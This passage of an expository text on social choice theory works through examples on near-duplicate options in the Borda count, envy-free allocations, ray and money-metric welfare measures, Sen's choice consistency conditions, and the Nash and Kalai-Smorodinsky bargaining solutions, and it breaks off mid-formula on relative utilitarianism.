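The winner depends on which side thought of more variants, and with enough of them a small minority can win. If only 10 of 100 people prefer the bus, adding nine successively worse bus lines is enough for the original line to beat the tram by 910 points to 900.

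The trick works because people agree that the variants are worse. If each group were evenly split on which of two bus lines is better, the tram would win with 120 points to 90 for each bus line. But slightly worse versions of a proposal are easy to invent. Removing every option that everyone ranks below some other option would solve the problem in the table, but this can fail if a single person disagrees. If one tram supporter prefers the second bus line to the first, the second line stays on the list and the first beats the tram by 139 points to 120.

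Maskin does not discuss near-duplicates, but two of the paper's footnotes are relevant to them. In one, Maskin treats an absent candidate as one whom everyone ranks last, and defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the order of two others when some voters move the spoiler from last place to first. This move never puts the spoiler between the other two, so modified independence rules out spoilers in this sense. The second bus line is not a spoiler by this definition, because 40 people rank it between the first bus line and the tram.

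The other footnote gives a reason for assuming that the observer is ignorant. If society adopts a rule long before using it, nobody yet knows what the options will be, so any option is as likely as any other to fall between two others. That may be a good reason for choosing the Borda count in advance, but the ignorance ends once the options are listed. Anyone who reads the two bus proposals can see that the second one's position is no evidence of how strongly people prefer the first to the tram. A neutral rule can't use this knowledge, because it must treat the second bus line like any other option.

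The analyst therefore has to deal with duplicates before counting, most safely by fixing the list and a rule for merging similar proposals before anyone reports a ranking. If people have already reported their rankings, the analyst can merge the variants and count again. If the order of the main options changes, the first result depended on how the list was drawn up, and the analyst should publish both counts.

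## Using people's indifference curves

Counting positions requires a finite list of options, but there are infinitely many ways to divide apples and oranges between two people. A social ranking can instead use the structure of people's preferences over goods. Here each option is an *allocation*, which gives every person a bundle of goods. People care only about their own bundle and prefer more of every good to less.

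An *indifference curve* joins all the bundles that one person finds equally good. If someone always values one orange the same as three apples, then 4 apples and 4 oranges, 7 apples and 3 oranges, and 1 apple and 5 oranges all lie on one curve, which in this case is a straight line. Most people's curves bend, because the more apples they have, the more of them they will give up for another orange. The slope of the curve at a bundle is the *marginal rate of substitution*, the rate at which the person would just be willing to swap a little of one good for the other. Drawing these curves doesn't require utility numbers or comparisons between people.

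### Judging whether anyone envies another

Many people think a division is fairer if nobody would rather have somebody else's bundle. Economists call such an allocation *envy-free*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. In allocation S, Ann has 10 apples and 2 oranges, and Bob has 3 apples and 11 oranges. In allocation T, one apple and one orange have moved from Bob to Ann. Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S, whatever their tastes.

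Whether either allocation is envy-free does depend on Ann and Bob's tastes. Suppose first that both find 7 apples as good as 9 oranges, so each values a bundle at 9 per apple and 7 per orange. Suppose instead that both find 9 apples as good as 7 oranges, so the values are 7 per apple and 9 per orange.

| Shared tastes | Ann's bundle in S | Bob's bundle in S | Ann's bundle in T | Bob's bundle in T |
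|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 per apple, 7 per orange | 104 | 104 | 120 | 88 |
| 7 per apple, 9 per orange | 88 | 120 | 104 | 104 |

With the first tastes, S is envy-free and Bob envies Ann in T. With the second, T is envy-free and Ann envies Bob in S. Anyone who gives weight to envy will want to rank S higher in the first case and T higher in the second. Arrow's independence does not allow this, because Ann prefers T to S and Bob prefers S to T in both cases. To know whether Ann envies Bob, one has to know how she ranks a third allocation, in which the two have exchanged bundles.

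Comparable utilities do not solve the problem. Fleurbaey (2003), *On the informational basis of social choice*, offers another example. Allocation x gives Ann 4 units of one good and 6 of another, and gives Brian 7 and 5. Allocation y gives Ann 5 and 7, and Brian 6 and 4. In two different profiles, Ann's utility is 20 in x and 24 in y, and Brian's is 24 in x and 20 in y. The utility version of independence therefore requires the same ranking in both profiles, and the symmetry of the numbers suggests a tie. Yet in one profile, both people find the two bundles in x equally good and agree that Brian's bundle in y is worse than Ann's. In the other, they find the two bundles in y equally good and agree that Ann's bundle in x is worse than Brian's.

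If the utilities already reflected everything that matters about a person's situation, independence would discard nothing important. But Fleurbaey points out that most of the work would then lie in constructing those utilities, which independence doesn't help with. The argument requires only that some reasonable judgement about a division depends on the shape of people's indifference curves, so envy need not be the right test of fairness.

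### How much of the curves a ranking needs

Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, ask how much information about indifference curves a rule needs. They consider a fixed group of people who divide two or more goods that come in any quantity. They weaken Arrow's independence several times, each time letting the rule use one further kind of information about each person's curves through the two bundles being compared. For each version, they ask whether the rule can satisfy weak Pareto without a dictator, and whether it can also satisfy *anonymity*, which here means that the social ranking stays the same if people exchange both their bundles and their preferences.

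| What the rule may use besides people's preferences between x and y | Possible without a dictator? | Possible with anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| The slope of each curve at the bundle | No | No |
| Each curve within a fixed distance of the bundle | Yes | No |
| Each curve within the total resources that x and y require | No | No |
| The point where each curve crosses a fixed ray | Yes | Yes |

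Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton proved in 1989 that weak Pareto and Arrow's independence, which lets the social ranking of two allocations depend only on how people rank those two, lead to a dictator in this setting too. Some pairs of bundles can only be ranked one way, because one contains more of everything. But each person could rank many sets of three allocations in any order. By Arrow's theorem, each such set has a dictator, and because the sets overlap, they can be linked to show that the dictator is always the same person. This person is a dictator over all allocations in which everyone has at least something.

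**Slopes.** An obvious step is to let the social ranking of two allocations also depend on the slopes of people's indifference curves at their bundles. At an efficient allocation everyone has the same slope, which works like a price, so an analyst could use it to value each bundle and compare people's implicit incomes. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that there is still a dictator, because slopes don't determine how a person ranks bundles that are far apart. Suppose Bob would give up four oranges for an apple when he has 2 apples and 8 oranges, one orange when he has 4 of each, and a quarter of an orange when he has 8 apples and 2 oranges. He could still rank these three bundles in any order, because his curve through each of them could pass above or below the other two. Arrow's theorem therefore applies among preference profiles that have these slopes. The hard part of the proof is extending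 the result to all other profiles.

*Informational Requirements for Social Choice in Economic Environments* (Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma 2000), an earlier version of the paper, shows that slopes are enough for a rule that only separates good allocations from the rest. For instance, the rule can approve an allocation if there are prices at which all the bundles cost the same and nobody could buy anything better for the same money. However, this rule ranks all the allocations it rejects as equal, even when everyone prefers one of them to another, so it can't measure how bad they are.

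**Curves within a fixed distance.** Here the rule can use the part of each indifference curve within a fixed distance of the person's bundle, say one unit. One rule without a dictator follows Ann's preferences unless she is so poor in both allocations that her two curves lie entirely within one unit of having nothing, in which case it follows Bob's. Avoiding a dictator this way achieves little, since Bob decides only when Ann is close to destitute.

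No rule of this kind can treat people alike. Suppose Ann's and Bob's curves are identical near the four bundles in the table below but differ further away. Ann prefers 20 apples and 1 orange to 1 apple and 20 oranges, but she prefers 1 apple and 10 oranges to 10 apples and 1 orange. Bob has the opposite preference on both pairs.

| Allocation | Ann's apples and oranges | Bob's apples and oranges |
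|---|---|---|
| K | 20 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| L | 1 and 20 | 1 and 10 |
| M | 1 and 10 | 1 and 20 |
| N | 10 and 1 | 20 and 1 |

Both people prefer K to L and M to N, so weak Pareto ranks K above L and M above N. If Bob had the same preferences as Ann, anonymity would tie L with M and K with N, since in each case the two people have only swapped bundles. Bob's preferences do differ from Ann's, but the differences lie too far from the bundles for the rule to take into account, so it must still tie these pairs. The ranking is then cyclic, because K is above L, which ties with M, which is above N, which ties with K. Using preferences farther from the bundles doesn't help, because the same argument works with proportionally larger bundles.

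The rule could instead use only the part of each indifference curve made up of bundles that could arise. To compare allocations x and y, it would take the smallest total of each good that makes both possible and use the part of each curve within those totals. This often covers far more of a curve than a small fixed distance does, but the rule must again be dictatorial.

The proof uses allocations that contain only apples. When there are no oranges, the part of a curve within the available resources is a single point, so it shows only who has more apples in which allocation. For any x and y, one can find an apples-only allocation that everyone likes slightly better than x and another that everyone likes slightly less than y. The rule doesn't depend on the curves outside the available resources, so the proof can extend them to reach these allocations. If society ranks x above y, then by weak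 Pareto and transitivity it must also rank the first apples-only allocation above the second. The same steps through oranges-only allocations carry the ranking back to x and y in another profile, where people have different curves but still rank x and y as before. The rule therefore satisfies Arrow's independence, at least where nobody is indifferent. Multiplying the available resources by any fixed factor doesn't change this, because any multiple of zero oranges is zero.

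**One point on a fixed ray.** A rule can satisfy weak Pareto and treat people alike using only one point on each indifference curve, provided that all the points lie on the same line from the origin. So the rule needs a common standard that doesn't depend on the bundles being compared, and even a lot of information near those bundles can't replace it.

### The ray method

The idea goes back to *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (Pazner and Schmeidler, 1978), which proposed that a division is fair if there is a single bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own. We can turn this into a ranking by choosing a reference bundle, for example one apple and one orange. A person's score at an allocation is the number s for which they are indifferent between their own bundle and s times the reference bundle. The multiples of the reference bundle form a ray from the origin, and the score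 marks where the person's indifference curve through their own bundle crosses it. The method ranks allocations by their lowest score.

Suppose Ann would always swap one orange for three apples, while Bob would always swap three oranges for five apples. S is now an allocation that gives Ann 4 of each fruit and Bob 6 of each, and T is the result of moving 4 of Bob's apples to Ann.

| | Ann's apples and oranges | Bob's apples and oranges | Ann's score | Bob's score | Bob's score with other tastes |
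|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| T | 8 and 4 | 2 and 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Both bundles in S lie on the ray, so we can read their scores directly. In T, Ann's 8 apples and 4 oranges are as good to her as 5 of each, since she would give up three apples for an orange. Bob's 2 apples and 6 oranges are as good to him as 4.5 of each. The lowest score is 4 in S and 4.5 in T, so T ranks higher.

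In the last column, Bob's curves have a different shape, and he would swap five oranges for three apples. Losing the four apples now matters more to him, and what he has left in T is only as good to him as 3.5 of each fruit, so S ranks above T by 4 to 3.5. Bob prefers S to T either way, and Ann's preferences have not changed, so the method violates Arrow's independence. The reversal makes sense, though, because the transfer leaves Bob better off than Ann was in S if he cares mainly about oranges, but worse off than she was if he cares mainly about apples.

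Ranking allocations by the lowest score satisfies weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers one allocation to another, all the scores are higher there, including the lowest. It violates strong Pareto, because a gain for someone other than the worst-off person may leave the lowest score unchanged. Applying leximin to the scores satisfies strong Pareto.

The ranking depends on the choice of ray. With Bob's original tastes and a reference bundle of five apples and one orange, Ann scores 2 in S and 2.5 in T, while Bob scores 2.4 and 1.8. S now wins because its lowest score is 2 and T's is 1.8, although everybody's preferences are the same as when T won. Elisha Pazner suggested in 1979 using the total resources as the reference bundle, so that each score becomes a share of the total. In S, Ann is as well off as if she had 40% of all the fruit. This is less arbitrary than picking a mixture at random,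 but it makes the ranking depend on what is available. If a good harvest raised the number of apples from 10 to 50, the ray would tilt to five apples for each orange and S would overtake T, even if nobody consumed the additional apples.

Keeping the ray fixed avoids this and makes the ranking stable under removal, but people's scores can then depend on bundles that are not available. On the ray with five apples per orange, Ann's score in T depends on how she values 12.5 apples and 2.5 oranges, although there are only 10 apples. Fleurbaey describes the general problem as a "trilemma", in which a reasonable social ranking cannot ignore all three of utility numbers, people's views on unavailable options, and which options are available. The fixed ray uses people's views on unavailable options, while Pazner's ray depends on which options are available.

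### Weak independence

The ray method satisfies *weak independence*, a condition that Fleurbaey recommends in place of Arrow's. Under this condition, the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x and y and on which options that person finds exactly as good as x or y. For allocations of goods, this means that if everyone's whole indifference curves through their bundles in x and y are the same in two profiles, society must rank x and y the same way in both. Hansson introduced the condition in *The independence condition in the theory of social choice* (1973), and Pazner applied it to economic allocations in 1979.

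When the options are a list of candidates and nobody is indifferent between any of them, each person's "curve" through a candidate contains only that candidate, so weak independence, read literally, is the same as Arrow's independence. With goods, the curve through a bundle also determines which bundles are better and which are worse. For a list, the condition must include this information explicitly. Fleurbaey does this by letting the comparison of x with y depend on which options each person ranks above and below them. The Borda count meets this version of the condition, because an option's points depend only on what each voter ranks below it. So does any rule that meets Maskin's modified independence, since the options above and below x and y determine how many lie between them.

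Weak independence allows many rules, including one by Fleurbaey and François Maniquet. Their rule is based on the smallest share of the total resources that can be obtained by averaging bundles, each of which somebody finds at least as good as their own. The larger this share, the higher the allocation ranks. The best allocations are those that a competitive market would produce if everyone started with the same budget, so nobody envies anyone.

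Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social choice and just institutions*, uses such rules to challenge the accepted view that social choice is impossible without interpersonal comparisons of well-being. That view is right if well-being means satisfaction. But the ray method does compare people in terms of goods, since it treats Ann at 4 as worse off than Bob at 6. An illness that halved Bob's enjoyment of everything, without changing which trades he would accept, would leave his score at 6. The defence, which Fleurbaey links to John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, is that people are responsible for how much satisfaction they get from their resources, and that society should treat this as a private matter. This is plausible for somebody with expensive tastes but much less so for somebody who is ill.

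### Money-metric utility

Applied economists more often use a set of reference prices than a reference bundle. A person's *money-metric utility* is the smallest income that, at the reference prices, would buy a bundle at least as good as the one they have. Lionel McKenzie and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1957 and 1974. To calculate it, the analyst

1. estimates the person's indifference curves, usually from what people buy at different prices and incomes;
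2. finds the curve through the person's actual bundle;
3. finds the cheapest bundle on that curve at the reference prices, and records what it costs.

Someone who buys their favourite affordable bundle at the reference prices has a money-metric utility equal to what they spend. The two amounts can differ for people who face other prices or receive goods they did not choose.

This example uses S and T again, with Bob's original tastes. If both fruits cost £3, Ann would buy only oranges, since an orange is worth three apples to her. Her bundle in S is as good to her as 5⅓ oranges, which cost £16. Bob would also buy only oranges, and would need 9.6 of them to match his bundle in S, at a cost of £28.80. If apples cost £1 instead, Bob would buy 16 apples to match it.

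| Reference prices | Allocation | Ann | Bob | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples £3, oranges £3 | S | £16 | £28.80 | £16 |
| | T | £20 | £21.60 | £20 |
| Apples £1, oranges £3 | S | £16 | £16 | £16 |
| | T | £20 | £12 | £12 |

If we compare the lowest figures, T ranks above S at the first prices and below it at the second, although both people's indifference curves stay the same. Economists usually evaluate a reform at the prices before it or the prices after it, which gives the "equivalent" and "compensating" variations used in compensation tests. These can rank two reforms differently because they use different reference prices. The ranking also depends on how we combine people's figures. At £3 for each fruit, S has the higher total, £44.80 against £41.60, although T has the higher minimum.

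In 1988, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised the more serious objection that a welfare measure based on these figures can reject a transfer of goods from a richer person to a poorer one with the same tastes. Suppose two people use apples and oranges only to make a juice that needs equal amounts of both, and each fruit costs £1 at the reference prices. The poorer has 20 of each and the richer 80 of each, so their money-metric utilities are £40 and £160. If the richer person gives the poorer 10 apples and 1 orange, the poorer can use 21 of each, worth £42, and the richer can use 70 of each, worth £140, so the poorer gains £2 and the richer loses £20.

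A measure would have to give a lot of weight to reducing inequality to rank this transfer as an improvement, and sending fewer oranges can make the exchange as lopsided as one likes. Only a measure that gives absolute priority to the worse-off person ranks every such transfer as an improvement. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics "is flawed". In 2011, Fleurbaey and Maniquet instead took the result as a reason to rank situations by how the worst-off person fares.

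Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, reject the premise both sides share, that a measure must count every transfer from richer to poorer as an improvement. In the juice example, the transfer leaves the poorer person with 9 spare apples and the richer with 9 spare oranges. No fruit was wasted before the transfer, and the £18 worth now wasted equals the fall in the sum of the two money-metric utilities. A measure that penalises both inequality and waste may reasonably count this transfer as a worsening.

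They therefore require a measure to approve a transfer between people with the same tastes only if it leaves two things unchanged, namely the total amount of each good and the smallest totals that could keep everyone as well off as they are. (Gérard Debreu and others measure waste as the distance between the two.) The remaining conditions are

- *anonymity*: exchanging the bundles of two people with the same preferences makes no difference;
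- *continuity*: small changes in the bundles do not cause jumps in the ranking;
- *monotonicity*: giving somebody more of every good, and nobody less of anything, is an improvement;
- *reference set welfarism*: the ranking depends only on people's scores, and a single family of ever larger sets of bundles determines the scores.

The last condition covers both methods. For the ray method, each set contains the bundles with no more of any good than some multiple of the reference bundle. For money-metric utility, each set contains the bundles that a given income can buy at the reference prices. In both cases, a person's score is the size of the largest set that contains nothing they prefer to their own bundle.

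Bosmans and colleagues prove that a social ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it uses money-metric utilities at some fixed reference prices and combines them in a way that is continuous, increases with each person's utility and never favours greater inequality. One direction is easy to see. The sum of everyone's money-metric utilities is the cost, at the reference prices, of the cheapest total bundle of goods that could keep everyone as well off as they are. A transfer that leaves this bundle unchanged also leaves the sum unchanged, so the poorer person gains as many pounds as the richer person loses. With any other family of sets, including the ray method's, some transfers that waste nothing raise the poorer person's score by an arbitrarily small amount but lower the richer person's by a fixed amount.

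The theorem is not an objection to ranking by the lowest ray score or by leximin, because the first violates monotonicity and the second violates continuity. So an analyst who gives absolute priority to the worst off can use either a ray or reference prices. An analyst who would let large gains to some people outweigh small losses to worse-off people has a good reason to use reference prices, if they accept the theorem's substantial assumption that a single family of sets should determine everyone's score.

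The theorem also doesn't specify the reference prices. Bosmans and colleagues suggest choosing a set of plausible prices and relying only on comparisons that hold for all of them. If oranges cost £3, T has the higher minimum when apples cost more than about £1.33, and S does when they cost less. An analyst who thinks apples could reasonably cost anything from £2 to £3 can report that T is better. If the plausible range is £1 to £3, the analyst should leave S and T unranked.

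## Choosing from a set of options instead of ranking pairs

An analyst may leave two allocations unranked because each comes out ahead at some plausible prices, but still have to recommend one of them. Other tasks, such as drawing up a shortlist of reforms or settling the terms of an agreement, require a selection from the start. A *choice rule* selects one or more options from the available set. If it selects several, it leaves open which of them to take.

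### Alpha and beta

A social ranking links the choices from different option sets, because society always picks whatever stands highest on the same list. A choice rule need not have any such list behind it. Sen separated two requirements that a ranking would guarantee:

- *Alpha*: if the rule chooses x from a set, it also chooses x from every smaller set that contains x.
- *Beta*: if the rule chooses both x and y from a set, then from every larger set it chooses both or neither.

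Alpha is like saying that the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in their own country. Beta is like saying that if two runners are joint fastest in their country, either both are the fastest in the world or neither is.

A rule meets both conditions exactly when it always chooses the top options in one transitive ranking, so requiring both means requiring a single social ranking, as in Arrow's theorem. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) notes that this consistency is natural for a rule that maximises an explicit objective. It is less obviously right for a rule that must build its scale from the available options.

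Leaving lotteries aside for now, the rule "choose every undominated option" satisfies alpha but violates beta. In one example, two people have utilities of (1, 3) for option x, (3, 1) for y and (2, 4) for z. The rule chooses both x and y when only those two are available, since each is better for one person. If z becomes available, both people prefer it to x but only person 2 prefers it to y, so the rule chooses y and z. This violates beta because the rule chose x and y together and then dropped only x. The rule satisfies alpha because an option that is undominated in a large set is also undominated in any smaller set that contains it. Ruth and Tom's choice of holidays also violated beta, because home joined the coast and the hills on the list after the city became unavailable.

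This failure is not a reason to reject the rule for drawing up a shortlist. The rule chooses both x and y because neither dominates the other, and they need not be equally good. But an inefficiency measure that scored every undominated option zero would treat x and y as equally good, and it would have to change x's score when z was added.

With lotteries, the rule cannot even come from comparing options in pairs. The city is undominated when the only other holiday is the coast or the only other is the hills, but when all three are available, a coin toss between the coast and the hills dominates it. This breaks another of Sen's conditions, gamma, which requires that an option chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from the two sets combined. A rule meets both alpha and gamma exactly when it chooses the options that are at least as good as every other in pairwise comparisons.

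### Welfarism for choice rules

Some moral views break alpha. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has suggested that we should spare a billion people a very slight impairment rather than spare a hundred thousand a moderate one, but that we should help the hundred thousand if saving one person from death is also an option. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, gives a small numerical version with eight people:

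| Option | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Persons 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A person's harm under an option is how much less they get than under their best available option. A harm counts only if it is at least half as large as every harm that anyone else would suffer under another option, and the rule chooses the option with the smallest total of harms that count. When all three options are available, the totals are 4 for a, 3 for b and 7 for c, so the rule chooses b. Persons 4 to 8 would each suffer a harm of 1 under b, but these harms don't count because they are less than half of person 1's possible harm of 3. If a is no longer available, person 1 gets 0 under both b and c and so suffers no harm. The harms of 1 then count, the totals are 5 for b and 4 for c, and the rule chooses c.

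This rule is not based on a ranking, but it uses only people's welfare. Nebel therefore defines welfarism directly for choice rules. A choice rule is welfarist if the options it chooses depend only on the lists of welfare levels that the available options offer. Within a single profile, this is equivalent to three conditions.

- *Pareto indiscriminability*: if two available options give everyone the same welfare, the rule chooses both or neither.
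- *Redundant contraction*: alpha, restricted to the removal of redundant options. An option is redundant if another available option gives everyone the same welfare.
- *Redundant expansion*: beta, restricted to the addition of redundant options.

Pareto indiscriminability is the counterpart of Pareto indifference, and it is not enough alone. In Sen's example, the food transfer and the torture gave the same welfare levels. Here are two rules that treat them differently:

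| Available options | Rule 1 chooses | Rule 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Food, torture | Both | Both |
| Torture, no change | Both | Both |
| Food, no change | Food | Food |
| Food, torture, no change | All three | Food and torture |

Both rules satisfy Pareto indiscriminability, yet both choose the food transfer over no change, and neither chooses the torture over no change. Rule 1 violates redundant contraction because it chooses "no change" from the full list but not after the torture is removed. Rule 2 violates redundant expansion because it chooses both the torture and "no change" when they are the only options, but only one of them when the food transfer is added.

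To see why the three conditions are sufficient, take two option sets A and B that offer the same lists of welfare levels. Suppose that the rule chooses x from A and that y in B gives everyone the same welfare as x.

1. Combine A and B. The rule must choose something from the combined set. Every option in B has a counterpart in A with the same welfare levels, so by Pareto indiscriminability the rule chooses at least one option that belongs to A.
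2. By redundant contraction, the rule also chooses that option from A alone, together with x.
3. By redundant expansion, it must then choose x from the combined set as well.
4. By Pareto indiscriminability it also chooses y from the combined set, and by redundant contraction it chooses y from B.

Nebel extends the result across profiles by adding an independence condition. If every option in a set has the same welfare levels in two profiles, the rule must make the same choice from that set in both. Nebel also assumes that there are infinitely many options and that any of them can have any attainable list of welfare levels. With these conditions, a single rule for choosing among lists of welfare levels covers every profile.

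This independence condition concerns the whole set of available options, so a rule can use third options when it compares two others. For example, the rule that divides each agent's cost by its range over the options violates independence as a ranking, but as a choice rule it is welfarist in Nebel's sense, because the range depends only on the costs of the available options.

A Borda count that recalculates its points is not welfarist in this sense. If five voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, A wins by 10 points to 9. If an exact duplicate of C is then added and shares points with C, first place becomes worth 3 points and B wins by 16 to 15, although the duplicate offers nobody anything new. Checking whether an exact duplicate can change the result is a good test for any measure, and it is much easier to pass than full alpha and beta.

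### Nash's bargaining solution

The best-known choice rules that use only people's utilities come from the theory of bargaining. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) studies two people who can gain by cooperating and must agree on how. If they fail to agree, they end up at the *disagreement point*, where Nash sets both utilities to zero, though the unit of each person's utility remains arbitrary. The two can agree on lotteries, so if two pairs of utilities are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is too.

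Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair of utilities and meets four conditions:

- *Rescaling*: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number multiplies that person's chosen utility by the same number.
- *Pareto*: no other attainable pair is better for both people.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two people leaves the set of attainable pairs unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Removal*: if some pairs become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

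The removal condition is alpha with the disagreement point held fixed. Beta adds nothing here, because the rule never chooses more than one pair. Nash defends the condition by arguing that two people who would agree on a bargain should also be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the other bargains.

The only rule that meets all four conditions chooses the pair with the highest product u₁u₂ among those where both people gain. Nash's proof uses units in which this pair is (1, 1). No attainable pair can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give an attainable pair with a product above 1. The attainable set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every pair in the square were attainable, the Pareto and symmetry conditions would require choosing (1, 1). Removing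 the unattainable pairs leaves (1, 1) available, so the removal condition requires choosing it in the original problem too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double every product and leave the choice unchanged.

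Independence and Pareto usually conflict, but in this setting the removal and rescaling conditions together almost imply Pareto. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) proves that Nash's theorem still holds if the Pareto condition is replaced by the requirement that both people gain something. Suppose the attainable pairs are all non-negative utilities that total at most 10, and a rule wastefully picks (4, 4). Remove every pair with a total above 8. Since (4, 4) is still available, the removal condition requires the rule to pick it again. But the smaller set is the original one with both people's utilities multiplied by 0.8, so the rescaling condition requires (3.2, 3.2), and the rule cannot satisfy both.

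### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Critics have objected to the removal condition since the 1950s. Nakamura (2025) summarises the complaint that removing options can shift bargaining power, and that the condition prevents a solution from reflecting this shift. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the removal condition with a monotonicity condition. If new options leave person 1's range of attainable utilities unchanged but let person 2 get more for each utility that person 1 might get, then person 2 must not end up worse off.

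The resulting rule gives both people the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. On a graph, it draws a line from the disagreement point to the *ideal point*, the imaginary option that gives each person the utility of their own best available option, and takes the highest attainable point on the line. Here is how the two rules respond to a cap on person 2's utility:

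| Attainable utilities | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most 10 | (10, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Total at most 10, person 2 at most 5 | (10, 5) | (5, 5) | (6.67, 3.33) |

With the cap, Nash's rule still picks (5, 5), as the removal condition (alpha) requires. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule violates this condition because it gives each person two thirds of their best possible gain.

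Nash's rule violates monotonicity in other cases. If the attainable pairs are the lotteries over (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), it picks (7, 7). Adding (10, 6) lets person 2 get more at every positive utility for person 1. But Nash's rule now picks (10, 6), so person 2's utility falls from 7 to 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves from (7, 7) to about (7.14, 7.14). According to *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, no rule that satisfies Nash's other three conditions satisfies both removal and monotonicity.

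If the two people's utilities are comparable, the cap doesn't seem to justify taking anything from person 2, since (5, 5) was an equal division and still is. If they are not comparable, the equality of 5 and 5 means nothing, and the available options are the only common standard. Nash's rule then gives person 2 the best outcome they could get and person 1 only half of theirs, which is hard to defend as equal treatment. But under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, removing options that only person 2 wanted benefits person 1, even though nobody was going to choose them. Their rule is therefore safer when neither person controls which options are available.

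With three or more people, Kalai and Smorodinsky's line can lead to a dominated outcome. Suppose persons 1 and 2 compete for a prize and person 3 gains fully whoever wins. Equal fractions would give everyone half of their best gain, although person 3 could have all of it without reducing the others' gains. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) extends the rule to any number of people by applying leximin to the fractions, which gives person 3 the full gain.

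### Keeping reference points fixed

Most welfare comparisons have no disagreement point. If a town has to assign its children to schools, "no agreement" is not a real outcome with known utilities. *No independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the removal condition cannot hold without a disagreement point. For example, let the options be all the lotteries between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Pareto and symmetry lead to (5, 5). Now keep only the lotteries between (10, 0) and (5, 5). The removal condition requires (5, 5) again. But if the zero of utility is arbitrary, we can subtract 5 from person 1's utilities and then double both people's, which turns the smaller problem into the original one. The solution to the smaller problem must therefore be its midpoint, (7.5, 2.5).

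Roth (1977), in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem*, treated Nash's condition as one of a family. Each version requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options are removed, provided that some reference point doesn't change. In Nash's version, the reference point is the disagreement point, which is specified separately from the set of options. Roth also considered two reference points determined by the options: the ideal point and the *point of minimal expectations*, an imaginary option that gives each person the lowest utility they get anywhere on the Pareto frontier.

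For Ruth and Tom's holidays, the ideal point is (10, 10) and the point of minimal expectations is (0, 0). Removing home changes neither point. Without the hills, the frontier runs from the coast at (10, 0) to the city at (4, 4), so the ideal point becomes (10, 4) and the point of minimal expectations becomes (4, 0). Ruth's minimum is 4, not the 2 she would get at home, because home is dominated and so is not on the frontier.

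The condition becomes weaker as more points must stay fixed, because it applies to fewer removals. Gonczarowski and Segev hold both the ideal point and the point of minimal expectations fixed in the independence axiom for their inefficiency measure. In the lottery example, the removal shifts the ideal point from (10, 10) to (10, 5) and the point of minimal expectations from (0, 0) to (5, 0), so their axiom does not apply and the contradiction disappears. More generally, as Kıbrıs (2004) explains in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, two fixed points determine both the zero and the unit of a person's utility, so the condition never compares a problem with a rescaled copy of itself.

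A weaker condition also rules out fewer rules. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, points out that both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's meet the version that holds the disagreement point and the ideal point fixed. Nash's rule meets it because it meets the stronger condition, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's does because the line between the two points doesn't move and its highest attainable point is still available. The choice of reference point therefore has to be justified on other grounds, and it affects the result. In the problem with the cap, maximising the product of gains over the disagreement point gives (5, 5), but maximising the product of gains over the point of minimal expectations gives (7.5, 2.5). Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, finds a similar discrepancy when people frame a negotiation as sacrifices from an ideal instead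 of gains over no agreement.

Peitler's own objection to both rules is about lotteries. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people. Both rules recommend tossing a coin and reject giving it to either person outright. But the coin toss's expected value to the arbitrator is the average of the two outcomes' values, so it can't exceed both. Many people would call the coin toss fairer. Peitler replies that its appeal comes from other things, such as people's feelings about the procedure, the need to break a tie or the risk of a biased arbitrator. That reply is more convincing for a measure of total welfare loss than for a judgement about fairness.

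Peitler therefore requires that an option chosen when lotteries are unavailable still be chosen when lotteries become available, and that any available lottery between two chosen options also be chosen. Only one rule satisfies these requirements together with the weaker removal condition and suitable versions of Pareto, symmetry and rescaling. It sets each person's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at their best available option, and chooses the options with the highest total utility on this scale.

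## Rescaling utilities by the options available

Where there is no disagreement point, Peitler's scale can take its zero from each person's worst available option instead. Ranking options by the sum of the rescaled utilities is called *relative utilitarianism*. The score of an option x is

U(x) = Σ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

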